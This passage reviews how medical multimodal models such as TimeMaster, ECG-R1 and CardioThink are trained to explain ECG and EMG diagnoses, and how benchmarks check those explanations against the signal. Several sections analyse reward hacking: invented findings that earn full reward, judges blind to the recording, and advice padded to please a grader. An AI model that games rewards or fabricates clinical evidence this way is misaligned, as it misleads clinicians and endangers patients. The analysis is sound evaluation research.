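The ECG training data came from an existing set of questions about twelve-lead, ten-second recordings. Langer and colleagues kept 3,138 different questions and paired them with ECGs to make over 230,000 examples. For each example, they gave GPT-4o a plot of the ECG, some clinical context, the question and two possible answers. In the prompt, they told it to analyse the ECG "without presuming a particular answer", but also gave it the correct answer and told it to finish with that. They also forbade it to express uncertainty, so even a rationale for an unreadable tracing would sound confident.

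When Langer and colleagues tested GPT-4o on plots without giving it the correct answers, it got only 33.3% of the ECG questions right. They list this as a limitation and expect curated rationales to be better, though they reviewed some of GPT-4o's by hand.

The most accurate model, a Flamingo version of Llama with 3 billion weights, answered 46.25% of the test questions correctly. Its F1 score was 40.25, against 16.47 for random answers. A smaller Llama with a ready-made signal encoder, Chronos-2, reached an F1 score of 41.92. The student did better than its teacher, GPT-4o, probably because the student's training data included the correct answers. The rationales had no comparable source of truth, because GPT-4o wrote them from plots it read poorly.

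Imitation can therefore teach a model textbook wording instead of how to read the signal. Training minimises the loss

L = −Σ ln P(next word | signal, question, words so far)

over the rationale and the answer alike. Suppose GPT-4o describes the P waves as "absent" in 90% of its rationales for atrial fibrillation and as "unclear" in the other 10%, whatever the plot shows. A model that has recognised atrial fibrillation and gives "absent" a probability of 90% has an average loss on that word of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33. No model can do better, even one that measures every P wave. Reading the P waves lowers the loss only if GPT-4o's choice of words depended on them. The model still has to recognise atrial fibrillation from the signal, but it can do that in any way that works and then recite the usual signs.

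Many of the resulting rationales will still be true, because patients with a disease usually have its typical signs. GPT-4o may also have read easy features, such as the heart rate, correctly from the plots. False rationales are most likely for patients who have the disease without the usual sign, or whose label is wrong. Cardiologists later reviewed some of the model's rationales, but training included no such check. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models tested could recall the criteria for a diagnosis but mostly failed to connect them to the ECG. This pattern is what one would expect from recitation, but it does not show that imitation was the cause.

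### What TimeMaster's score counts

Zhang and colleagues trained TimeMaster on all six TimerBed tasks, using both imitation and reinforcement learning. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model that accepts images, and gave it each signal as a line plot. TimeMaster's output has up to three parts, each between its own tags: the reasoning, the label and an optional extension, which for EMG is advice on the patient's care.

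The team first trained the model on rationales from GPT-4o, about 1,000 per task but fewer for EMG. They kept only those that ended in the correct label, so a rationale with false reasoning could still pass if its label was correct. In one published example, about whale calls, GPT-4o supports its conclusion with "the information that the ground truth is NO WHALE". GPT-4o had apparently been given the answer, in which case the filter could reject almost nothing.

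Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward made up of three scores:

- The format score F is 1 if all the tags are in order and the reasoning and label are not empty, and 0 otherwise.
- The label score H is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise.
- The judge score S is the average of four marks between 0 and 1 that GPT-4o gives the advice, for being specific, appropriate, relevant and deep. It is 0 if the label is wrong.

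The total is r = 0.1 F + 0.9 H + w S. In the main experiments w was 0, so the judge had no influence. In the case studies with advice, w was 1.

The model writes five answers for each signal, and training compares them with one another. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of the five rewards) / standard deviation of the five rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the reasoning, the label or the advice.

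Here are five invented answers to one EMG window from the man with nerve disease, recorded while his muscle was contracting.

| Answer | S | Reward, w = 0 | Advantage | Reward, w = 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Neuropathy", true description of the potentials, detailed advice | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 0.80 |
| 2. "Neuropathy", invented fibrillation potentials at rest, detailed advice | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 0.80 |
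| 3. "Neuropathy", true description, vague advice | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| 4. "Myopathy", true description, detailed advice | 0 | 0.1 | −1.99 | 0.1 | −1.92 |
| 5. "Neuropathy", true description, a missing tag, fairly detailed advice | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 0.16 |

Answer 2 describes a resting muscle that isn't in the recording window, yet it gets the same advantage as answer 1. With the judge switched on, it does much better than answer 3, which is truthful but gives vague advice. Inventing a finding isn't penalized, although leaving out a tag lowers the reward by 0.1.

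Training could still favour true statements indirectly if the model relies on its reasoning to choose a label, because accurate descriptions should then lead to correct labels more often. But "fibrillation potentials at rest" leads to "neuropathy" whether or not the recording shows them. Zhang and colleagues also report that the reasoning and the label sometimes disagree, so the model may not always rely on its reasoning.

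Even this pressure disappears once the model gets the labels right. If w is 0 and all five answers have the correct label and format, each gets a reward of 1.0 and an advantage of zero, so the comparison doesn't favour any wording over another, even if some of it is false.

### A judge that does not receive the signal

The judge prompt in Zhang and colleagues' appendix confirms that GPT-4o scores only the advice. GPT-4o receives the reasoning and the predicted label as background and judges whether the advice suits them. It receives no plot or measurements, so it can notice advice that contradicts the reasoning but can't check the reasoning against the recording. Advice that follows logically from invented fibrillation potentials would satisfy the criteria.

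The published examples show that such a judge can miss errors. For a healthy recording, the model advised the patient to continue "their current physical therapy regimen", although the task description mentions no therapy. GPT-4o scored this advice 0.80. For a recording labelled neuropathy, the model recommended a needle EMG, the test that had produced the recording. Zhang and colleagues present that advice as specific and appropriate.

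They also tested different combinations of rewards on the EMG task:

| Rewards used in training | Advice requested | Accuracy | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | No | 39.02% | |
| Label | No | 85.36% | |
| Format and label | No | 100% | |
| Format and label | Yes | 100% | 0.45 |
| Format, label and judge | Yes | 100% | 0.72 |

Training on GPT-4o's score raised that score from 0.45 to 0.72. This is weak evidence that the advice improved, because GPT-4o provided both the reward and the final score. If GPT-4o tends to give higher scores to long lists of tests and referrals, a model can score higher by recommending a spinal scan and a specialist to everyone, which could lead to unnecessary tests for patients. A fairer check would use neurologists who don't know which version wrote the advice, or at least a different judge, but Zhang and colleagues report neither.

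### Forty-one EMG windows

TimeMaster scored 100% on EMG, compared with 91.67% for GPT-4o with plots and examples and 86.67% for the best conventional network, but these scores seem to come from test sets of different sizes. Zhang and colleagues took the two lower scores from Liu and colleagues, whose test sets seem to have held only 15 windows for the networks and 12 for GPT-4o. The scores of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained are consistent with a test set of 41 windows, a fifth of the 205 in the data.

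| Training | Accuracy on EMG | Correct answers out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 34.15% | 14 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 48.78% | 20 |
| Both | 100% | 41 |

Two other scores in the same comparison, 17.03% for the untrained model and 18.94% for the language model Time-MQA, do not match any whole number out of 41, so they may be averages over several runs.

The 41 test windows are not independent, since they come from the same three men as the training windows. Even if they were, a perfect score on them would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as 91%, about what GPT-4o achieved. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone may have learned very little, since always answering "neuropathy" would score about the same.

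Zhang and colleagues also give the result over three runs as 100.0 ± 1.41. No run can score above 100%, so an average of 100% would require every run to score 100%, and the standard deviation would be 0. One mistake in one of the three runs would produce a standard deviation of 1.41 and an average of 99.2%, so the reported average is probably slightly too high.

On the ECG task, training with both imitation and reinforcement learning reached 60.00% accuracy, compared with 21.92% for imitation alone and 25.00% for reinforcement learning alone. The 25.00% result suggests that the four labels were equally common in the test set, in which case 60.00% is well above chance. If the labels were as unequal as in the public recordings, always answering "normal" would be at least as accurate.

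### Rewards for clinical structure and evidence

Several models from 2026 are trained with more elaborate rewards. *Reasoning Before Diagnosis* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents CardioThink, which has to discuss an ECG in a fixed clinical order. *ECG-R1* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for mentioning expected findings. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses hospital records and rewards risk scores that separate patients with different outcomes.

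| Model | What the reward counts in the reasoning | What it counts in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| TimeMaster, main experiments | Correct tags and some text | An exact match with the label |
| CardioThink | Correct tags and some text in each of four sections | Overlap with the correct set of diagnoses |
| ECG-R1 | Some text, and the share of expected phrases that appear | Overlap with the correct set of diagnoses |
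| TRIAGE | Nothing directly | Distance between the risk scores of patients with different outcomes |

A CardioThink explanation has four sections: rhythm, conduction, the shape of the waves and an overall impression. Each section that is not empty earns a fifth of a point, and correct tags earn another fifth. The diagnosis reward is 2 × (diagnoses in both sets) / (diagnoses in the correct set + diagnoses in the model's set). If a patient has a heart attack and a conduction block and the model names only the heart attack, the diagnosis reward is 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. If the model also writes in the conduction section that conduction is normal, it still gets full credit for that section because the section is not empty.

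The training data could encourage that mistake. The language model ECG-Chat wrote the original analyses, and a second model sorted them into the four sections. If the conduction section contained only "None", a script changed it to "No conduction abnormalities identified." The edited text would therefore report normal conduction even if ECG-Chat had not discussed conduction.

Wu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised the F1 score on one set of diagnoses from 64.11 to 67.03. The scores that GPT-4o gave the reasoning rose by about one to three points out of 100. The score for naming the right signs in the right place, for example, rose from 60.97 to 63.18. Medical experts also rated a sample of the reasoning, but only from the final model, so their ratings can't show whether the rewards improved it.

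ECG-R1 comes closer to rewarding true statements. A conventional program measures the heart rate, intervals and wave heights in every lead. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a large language model, then writes a rationale from these measurements, following a procedure from an ECG textbook. Jin and colleagues produced 30,000 rationales this way, each with six steps. For reinforcement learning, the same DeepSeek model picked up to three key phrases of at most six words from each step of a reference rationale. The evidence reward is the share of those phrases that appear in the matching step of the new answer, averaged over the six steps. The total reward adds this to a format score and a label score, each at most 1.

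Suppose the phrases for one step are "irregular RR intervals", "absent P waves" and "rate 80 bpm". An answer that contains the first two gets 2/3 for that step. If it says "no P waves" instead of "absent P waves", it gets only 1/3, because the program matches wording rather than meaning. An answer that denies "absent P waves" would still get credit for the phrase. The program doesn't penalize extra statements, so the model can add false findings to the expected ones.

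The reference phrases come from a text based on measurements of the same ECG. A model would find it hard to produce a phrase with a patient's exact PR interval without reading the signal. But DeepSeek is instructed to favour phrases that bear on the diagnosis, and a model that has guessed the diagnosis could often guess those phrases too.

The evidence reward seems to help mainly by preventing damage from the label reward. This table combines two comparisons by Jin and colleagues, with DeepSeek as the grader.

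| Measure | Imitation only | Then format and label rewards | Then all three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis accuracy | 79.33 | 79.96 | 80.29 |
| Key ECG features correctly covered, per ECG | 6.36 | 5.94 | 6.51 |
| Points for relevant evidence from specific leads | 5.53 | 4.72 | 5.81 |
| Use of actual ECG features, out of 100 | 79.92 | 78.53 | 80.57 |

When training rewarded only the format and label, the diagnoses became slightly more accurate but the explanations got worse. Answers also got shorter, presumably because the model lost no reward by leaving out the evidence. TimeMaster's main experiments also rewarded only format and label, so its reasoning may have worsened in the same way, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure this.

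Jin and colleagues also compared their rationales with those behind GEM, a 2025 model by Lan and colleagues. For GEM's training data, a language model wrote explanations from the diagnosis and measured features, without the textbook procedure. A model trained to imitate the new rationales scored 79.33 on diagnosis accuracy, compared with 74.32 for a model of the same design trained to imitate GEM's rationales for the same ECGs. The scores for using actual ECG features were 79.92 and 66.21. QoQ-Med, by Dai and colleagues, is an earlier attempt at reinforcement learning across medical images, signals and text. According to Jin and colleagues, it adapts group-relative training to different medical domains to reduce clinical bias, which is a different aim from making each statement about an ECG true.

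### When the grader is also the teacher

DeepSeek wrote the rationales that ECG-R1 was trained to imitate, selected the phrases that earned rewards, and graded ECG-R1's answers. A model trained to write like DeepSeek may get high marks from DeepSeek partly for its style, so Jin and colleagues had a second language model, GLM-5, grade the same answers.

| Measure | Gain from reinforcement learning, graded by DeepSeek | The same gain, graded by GLM-5 |
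|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis accuracy | +0.96 | +0.22 |
| Use of actual ECG features | +0.65 | +0.22 |
| Reasoning from evidence | +1.00 | −0.04 |
| Resemblance to a clinician's approach | +0.69 | +0.32 |

The gains from reinforcement learning almost disappear. ECG-R1 mostly keeps its advantage over GEM, with GLM-5 grading their diagnosis accuracy at 83.29 and 78.99. But the two graders rank the models differently on evidence from specific leads. DeepSeek gave ECG-R1 5.81 and GEM 4.41, while GLM-5 gave them 4.66 and 4.87.

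Jin and colleagues prefer DeepSeek to GPT-4o as a grader because they found GPT-4o too lenient. In one example, a model labelled an ECG normal although the reference listed signs of poor blood supply to the heart. GPT-4o noted the omission but wrote that the answer "mostly aligns" with the rhythm, whereas DeepSeek marked the conclusion as incorrect. Jin and colleagues chose the examples to support their choice of grader, so the examples don't show how often GPT-4o is too lenient. But GPT-4o also graded the reasoning of CardioThink and the advice of TimeMaster, and training against a lenient grader does little to stop a model from omitting serious findings.

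### Reasons for both outcomes

Jang and colleagues identify another problem with rationales written to fit a known answer. They asked language models to estimate from hospital records whether patients would die. When the models reasoned first, they tended to pick one outcome, list only the evidence for it and then become almost certain. For one open model, gpt-oss-120b, the lowest confidence for any of 3,228 patients was 0.9998, so a doctor could not use the scores to decide which patient to see first.

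TRIAGE instead writes two rationales for every patient, one for survival and one for death, and then gives a risk score without first choosing between them. To produce the training texts, a stronger model assumed each outcome in turn and listed only the observations that supported it, or left the rationale blank if there were none. Most patients have text for both outcomes, so the wording reveals less about the answer.

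Jang and colleagues trained the same small model by imitation in three ways on one set of intensive care records. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes, to measure how well the model ranked patients who died above the others. Training on labels alone scored 53.4. Training on rationales for only the true outcome did worse, at 43.1, and training on rationales for both outcomes did best, at 56.4. OpenTSLM's rationales also argued towards a known answer, but nobody has repeated this comparison on ECGs.

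Reinforcement learning then pushes apart the scores of patients with different outcomes. For a patient who died, the reward is

R = −average of [m − (s − s′)]₊²

where s is the patient's log-odds of death, s′ is a survivor's average log-odds over several answers, m is the desired gap, and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The average covers all the survivors in the batch. Suppose m is 2, the patient's log-odds are 1.5, and two survivors have −1 and 0.5. The first gap is 2.5, which is large enough. The second is 1, which is too small by 1, so the reward is −(0 + 1²)/2 = −0.5. The reasoning gets credit for the risk score that follows it, and nothing in the formula checks whether its statements are true.

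Even so, Jang and colleagues found that only 1.3% of the rationales mentioned a feature or value that was absent from the record. That is encouraging, but the model receives the records as text, so it can copy a potassium level. With an ECG, it would first have to find and measure the wave.

### Scoring statements against the signal

A reward could also use a program that measures the ECG. *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (2026) describes a software agent that checks whether the features named in a rationale are present in the recording. For a claim about an irregular rhythm, it would find the R peaks, calculate the RR intervals and compare their variation with normal limits. The agent evaluates finished rationales, but a developer could use its result as a reward. A similar program for EMG could reject the invented resting potentials in answer 2 if the data marked when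 the muscle was at rest, but TimerBed's recordings do not include this information.

Such a reward would penalize true statements about low P waves if the program checking them measured those waves poorly. A model could also get the full reward by stating only safe facts, such as a heart rate of 80 beats per minute, which can occur in both a steady rhythm and atrial fibrillation. To prevent this, the reward would also have to require findings that distinguish the chosen diagnosis from the alternatives.

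## Benchmarks that check written reasons against the ECG

In 2026, two research teams evaluated finished models using programs that measure the waves in an ECG. One team questioned a model about each finding that supports a diagnosis, and the other let the model write freely and then checked its statements against the recording. The models they tested date from early 2026 or before. Even those that were good at naming the diagnosis got much of the evidence in the signal wrong. Evaluations that compare a model's text only with other text can miss such errors.

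### Comparing text with text

The simplest scores count the words that a rationale shares with a reference text. Suppose the reference for recording B, the invented example of atrial fibrillation, is "RR intervals are irregular and P waves are absent." The rationale "RR intervals are regular and P waves are present" is wrong on both points but shares seven of its nine words (78%) with the reference, while "No P waves, and the beats come at unpredictable times" is correct on both but shares only three of its ten.

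BERTScore, a newer measure, compares numerical representations of the words, so it can give credit for "no" where the reference has "absent". But words with opposite meanings often have similar representations, because they occur in similar sentences. *Enhancing Explainable Cardiac Diagnosis with Guide-Grounded Multimodal LLMs* (2026) still uses BERTScore to score ECG reports, along with a language model's rating. Its system adds a guide distilled from ECG textbooks to every prompt, partly to encourage wording that follows the guidelines. Higher scores could therefore come from the wording rather than a better reading of the ECG.

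A language-model judge compares meaning, so it would detect that "regular" contradicts "irregular". But like TimeMaster's judge, it usually isn't given the ECG and compares the rationale with a reference text instead. Oh and colleagues object that the reference often comes from a language model too, so a high score mainly shows that one model's text resembles another's. Such a judge can assess whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is grounded in the ECG. The objection is weaker when the reference contains measurements of the same ECG, as it does for ECG-R1, because the judge can then detect a PR interval that contradicts the measured one. It still can't check statements about anything the reference omits.

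A good reference seems to help judges look past fluent wording. In *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026), cardiologists wrote reference answers to questions about heart care and listed the points each answer needed. *CardioBench* then scored language models' answers for overall quality and for the share of those points they covered. On emergency treatment, overall quality was 52 points higher than coverage on a 100-point scale, so answers that read well left out much of what the cardiologists required. On ECG reading, the gap was only 1.8 points because both scores were low, and fluent wording earned the models little credit when the judge had a cardiologist's reading for comparison.

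### Judges that receive the signal

A judge could also receive the recording itself. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Time Series Explanations*, Sivalingam, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in this role on 500 artificial series, none of them an ECG. Each series contained 100 to 500 numbers and came with a question and three possible explanations. One explanation was correct, one described the right pattern with altered numbers, and one was wrong.

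In one series, the value jumps from 16.17 to 89.20 at step 35, an increase of (89.20 − 16.17) / 16.17, or about 452%. The correct explanation gives 451.51%, the partly correct one gives 470.4%, and the wrong one reports no significant change. The two percentages look equally believable, so the judge has to find the two values and do the division.

The models had to pick the best of the three explanations and, in a separate test, label single explanations as correct, partly correct or wrong. Random guessing would be right a third of the time in either test. The models also wrote their own explanations, which human experts graded. The table shows averages over ten kinds of question.

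| Model | Picked the best of three | Labelled a single explanation correctly | Wrote a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 84% | 72% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74% | 56% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56% | 47% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 29% | 18% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41% | 35% | 31% |

Most of the models were better at judging explanations than at writing them. In one case, Qwen wrote that a change in variability happened at step 34 instead of step 45, but it picked the correct explanation from three options. Sivalingam and colleagues see this as a reason to use language models as judges.

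The style of the wrong explanations may have made judging easier, though, because they were written in long, hedged sentences. A judge could recognise this style, guess between the other two explanations, and pick the best one half the time without using the series. Llama and Claude 3 Haiku did no better than that. Qwen's 84% is too high for this strategy, so Qwen probably did use the series.

ECGs would be a harder test. When a series contained several anomalies, Qwen found exactly the right set in 12% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in 45%. A ten-second ECG with twelve leads and 500 samples per second contains 60,000 numbers, and the judge would have to find the beats before it could check the RR intervals. Specialised software can find the beats, and both of the ECG benchmarks from 2026 rely on it.

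### Four steps for every finding

Oh and colleagues built ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark around a program that measures each recording. A neural network first marks the P waves, QRS complexes and T waves in each lead. The program then applies rules to search for P waves the network missed, allow only one T wave per beat, and keep a wave only if it appears at the same time in at least four of the twelve leads. Next, it measures durations, intervals and heights, and converts them into findings. For example, a PR interval above 200 ms in most beats becomes "prolonged PR interval". Finally, it follows decision diagrams that combine findings into diagnoses. Three specialists in internal medicine checked these diagrams.

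On a public set of ECGs marked by experts, the program found every QRS complex, 97.8% of the P waves and 99.6% of the T waves. Following a common standard, Oh and colleagues counted the start or end of a wave as correct if it was within 150 ms of the expert's mark. An error of that size could make a normal PR interval look prolonged, so these figures show that the program finds the waves, but not that it measures intervals accurately.

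The team reduced this risk in other ways. They kept only ECGs for which the program's diagnosis matched the label in the source data. The three specialists reviewed the leads, time segments and measurements for 147 cases and supervised the team as it checked the rest by hand.

The benchmark has 6,443 cases, of which 3,084 come from a public collection called PTB-XL and 3,359 from another called MIMIC-IV-ECG. They cover 17 diagnoses:

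- three degrees of AV block
- four conduction faults within the ventricles
- a thickened left or right ventricle
- premature beats from the atria or the ventricles
- heart attack in three regions of the heart, and poor blood supply in the same three regions

For most diagnoses, each collection supplied about 100 ECGs with the condition and 100 without it, but PTB-XL supplied only three with second-degree AV block. The benchmark doesn't include atrial fibrillation, so it can't test a rationale about irregular RR intervals and missing P waves.

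Each case is a series of about eleven questions. Take an ECG with complete left bundle branch block. The model first has to say whether the ECG suggests this diagnosis. Whatever it answers, the examination moves on to the evidence, starting with the width of the QRS complex:

1. **Criterion.** Which of the listed criteria should a reader evaluate? The correct answer is the QRS duration.
2. **Finding.** Is the QRS duration prolonged on this ECG? It is.
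3. **Grounding.** Which of several time segments shows the finding, and which range contains the measured duration? The ranges run from 120–130 ms up to "above 160 ms".
4. **Decision.** Does the evidence so far confirm the diagnosis? The options are yes, no and "further findings are required". The last is correct, because a wide QRS complex also occurs in right bundle branch block.

The model then goes through the same steps for three more findings: deep downward S waves in leads V1 and V2, upright QRS complexes without an initial dip in the leads that face the left side of the heart, and notched R waves in those same leads. For the notches, it also has to pick the leads that show them. The correct decision becomes "yes" only after the fourth finding.

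Oh and colleagues calculate four scores from the answers:

- **Initial accuracy** is the share of correct answers to the opening question about the diagnosis.
- **Completion** is the share of cases in which the model gets through the whole chain of evidence without an error. A lenient version forgives wrong decisions at points where the correct answer is "further findings are required".
- **Depth** is the average number of steps, from 0 to 4, that the model passes for each finding. After an error, it receives the correct answers for that finding and goes on to the next.
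- **Accuracy with the evidence supplied** is the share of correct final decisions when the model has already received the correct answers to all earlier questions.

In the paper's example of depth, a model finds the right QRS segment but picks the wrong duration, so it scores 2.5 on the first finding. It scores 4 on the S waves by passing all four steps, 1 on the upright complexes because it reports them as absent, and 2 on the notches because it detects them but picks the wrong leads. Its depth on this ECG is the average of these scores, 9.5 / 4, or about 2.4.

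Completion is a harsh measure because small error rates compound over a long chain. A model with an 80% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly would complete 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the chains if its errors were independent. A low score should therefore be compared with human scores and with the score expected by chance.

### Right diagnosis, wrong evidence

For comparison, Oh and colleagues had two physicians, a general practitioner and a specialist in internal medicine, answer the same questions on 73 of the PTB-XL cases, one case for each route through the decision diagrams. They also calculated what random answers would score. The table shows results on PTB-XL, in percent except for depth. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025 and ECG-R1 from early 2026.

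| Who answered | Initial accuracy | Completion | Lenient completion | Depth (0–4) | Accuracy with the evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-R1 | 85.9 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 1.79 | 22.6 |
| GEM | 84.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 1.34 | 67.3 |
| OpenTSLM | 54.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.7 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 1.99 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 6.8 | 11.3 | 2.08 | 92.0 |
| Random answers | 49.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 33.7 |
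| General practitioner (73 cases) | 86.3 | 56.2 | 58.9 | 3.47 | 72.6 |
| Internal medicine specialist (73 cases) | 86.3 | 71.2 | 76.7 | 3.73 | 89.0 |

ECG-R1 named the diagnosis correctly in 85.9% of cases but completed the chain of evidence in only 6.4%. Its results on MIMIC-IV-ECG were similar, at 80.4% and 6.1%. The physicians named the diagnosis about as accurately and completed most of their chains, while ECG-R1 completed 8.2% on the same 73 cases. Physicians can therefore answer the questions from the plotted ECGs, but the specialist failed more than a quarter of the chains, so 100% would be an unrealistic target.

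The accuracy on each type of question, again for the 73 cases, shows where the chains broke.

| Question | ECG-R1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Internal medicine specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which criterion to evaluate | 85.2% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Whether the finding is present | 73.1% | 61.0% | 93.4% |
| Which leads show it | 53.7% | 68.3% | 100% |
| Which time segment shows it | 25.7% | 53.3% | 99.4% |
| Which range contains the measurement | 29.9% | 36.4% | 100% |
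| Whether the evidence is sufficient | 35.7% | 67.0% | 92.3% |

Both models could identify which signs matter for a diagnosis. But ECG-R1 located them in time about as well as guessing among four segments would, and its measurements were only somewhat better than guesses among five ranges. Its rationales are therefore likely to mention the right kinds of evidence, though doctors have little reason to trust the details. Oh and colleagues tested influence on the label by withholding or swapping the ECG, and the results help to show what the models used instead.

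ECG-R1's initial accuracy may also overstate its ability. Its developers trained it on ECGs from both PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG, and Oh and colleagues attribute its lead over the general models to this training.

### How much the answer format matters

When given all the evidence, ECG-R1 made the right final decision in only 22.6% of cases, worse than answering at random. It often chose "further findings are required" when nothing was missing. When Oh and colleagues removed that option and asked for a plain yes or no, its accuracy rose to about 90%, though it still gave the removed answer in up to 18% of its responses at one stage of the questioning. They suspect that training on a narrow range of instructions left the model unable to handle an unfamiliar option, but say that only a controlled change of wording could show how much of the difference this explains.

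This weakness also lowers completion, because every chain ends with such a decision. If ECG-R1 had got 90% of its final decisions right instead of 22.6%, and these errors were unrelated to its others, its lenient completion would have been about 27% instead of 6.7%. This rough estimate suggests that the reported figure partly measures how well the model follows instructions. Even 27% would be less than half of what the general practitioner achieved.

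Format doesn't fully explain the low scores. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, made 92% of the final decisions correctly when it had the evidence, but it completed about as few chains as ECG-R1. Multiple choice doesn't explain the low scores either, because scores fell slightly in another experiment where models had to state the time interval and the measurement themselves. ECG-R1 completed 5.8% of the chains and Gemini 3 Flash 6.3%. An interval counted as correct if it overlapped with the true one for at least half of the time the two covered together.

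Oh and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of minimum competence. They left out noisy recordings, patients with several conditions, and borderline measurements such as a PR interval of 205 ms. Cases in practice would often be harder. The benchmark also requires a model to report every finding in a fixed scheme, whereas an experienced doctor may stop as soon as one sign is enough for a diagnosis.

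The benchmark doesn't include the unclear cases, so it can't show whether a model holds back when it should. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Prediction* that evaluations should also score whether a system declines to answer or asks for a new recording when the evidence is poor.

A more important limit for written explanations is that the benchmark only measures how well a model answers questions about evidence that Oh and colleagues selected. When writing an explanation without such questions, the same model might mention only what it can identify clearly, or add false details that nobody asked for. Testing this requires a checker for free text.

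### Code that checks free text

*How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, by Maxwell Xu and colleagues, introduces a checker called ECG_ReasonEval. It tests separately whether the findings a model states are present in the signal (perception) and whether those findings fit the diagnosis (deduction).

To test perception, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 splits a rationale into individual findings. It then writes and runs a short Python program that checks each finding against the recording and returns true or false. A separate neural network supplies the positions of the waves. The system might extract "RR intervals between 520 and 1050 ms" and "no P waves before the QRS complexes" from the invented rationale for recording B.

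Xu and colleagues validated this method on 1,000 ECGs from 981 patients, each with a cardiologist's note. They used a tenth of the notes to tune the system and the rest to test it. As a control, they also swapped terms in the notes for their opposites, such as "wide" for "narrow" or "elevation" for "depression". A good checker should accept the original notes and reject the altered ones.

The system confirmed 83.0% of the findings in the original notes. It confirmed every finding in 66.9% of the original notes, compared with 12.4% of the inverted notes. The results depended heavily on which language model wrote the programs. With the older Claude 3 Haiku, the system confirmed every finding in only 24.4% of the original notes.

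The 12.4% probably understates how often the system accepts a single false statement, because a note fails if the system rejects even one finding. If an inverted note contained two false findings and the system independently accepted each 35% of the time, it would accept both in about 12% of cases (0.35 × 0.35). A doctor therefore can't assume that a "confirmed" mark beside one sentence has an error rate of one in eight.

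The physicians on the team examined the tuning-set notes that the system had rejected. In 63% of cases, the neural network had marked the waves wrongly. In 17%, the physicians agreed unanimously that the code was right and the cardiologist's note was wrong. One of these notes reported a short PR interval, but the physicians found it normal. Another reported QRS voltages high enough to suggest a thickened left ventricle, and the physicians disagreed. Other rejections came from differences as small as a millisecond, such as a QRS duration of 121 ms against a limit of 120 ms, or from phrases like "within normal limits", whose meaning depends on the patient's age.

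Xu and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that their system can find errors in expert notes. The tuning set contained about 100 notes, so if the system rejected a third of them, 17% of the rejected notes would be about six. The review covered only rejected notes, so it could not show how often the system had accepted a cardiologist's mistake.

To test deduction, the system deletes the diagnosis from the rationale and converts the remaining text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then searches for the most similar passages in a database of diagnostic criteria compiled from four medical reference websites. The score is the share of the closest passages that belong to the ECG's correct label. If four of the five closest passages for recording B describe atrial fibrillation, the rationale scores 0.8. To check this method, three physicians wrote their own criteria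 for each diagnosis, and the closest passage had the right label for 79% to 83% of them.

This search measures whether a rationale resembles a description of the correct disease, not whether its conclusion follows from its reasons. A model that mistakes AV block for atrial fibrillation gets no credit, even if it argues well from irregular beats to atrial fibrillation, because the system compares its text with the criteria for AV block.

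### Model rationales beside cardiologists' notes

Xu and colleagues tested four models on four tasks. One task was to choose among eight hospital diagnoses, and the other three were to choose diagnoses, rhythms or abnormal wave shapes from longer lists. Claude Opus 4.5 did the tasks twice, once with the ECGs as plots and once as raw numbers. The ranges in the table run from each model's lowest task score to its highest. Claude Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026.

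| Source of the text | Findings confirmed | Texts confirmed in full | Five closest passages with the correct label | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists' notes | 83% | 67% | | |
| Inverted notes | | 12% | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plots | 63–67% | 15–16% | 27–48% | 28–39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, plots | 52–59% | 3–6% | 20–25% | 20–22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, numbers | 53–66% | 2–9% | 9–22% | 14–18% |
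| OpenTSLM | 52–62% | 7–30% | 7–21% | 1–15% |
| QoQ-Med | 46–69% | 0–25% | 8–19% | 8–14% |

The cardiologists' notes set a practical ceiling of about 67% for texts confirmed in full. The checker makes mistakes, so even a model that wrote only true statements would probably not score much higher. Gemini's 16% is still poor against that ceiling, and most of Claude's results are lower than those of the inverted notes.

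Part of this gap may come from the length of the texts. If the system confirms 83% of findings, a note with two findings passes in full 69% of the time. If it confirms 65%, a rationale with four findings passes in full 18% of the time. These lengths are hypothetical, but they would reproduce most of the difference between the cardiologists and Gemini. The share of individual findings confirmed is a fairer comparison. The system failed to confirm about one in three of Gemini's findings and one in six of the cardiologists'.

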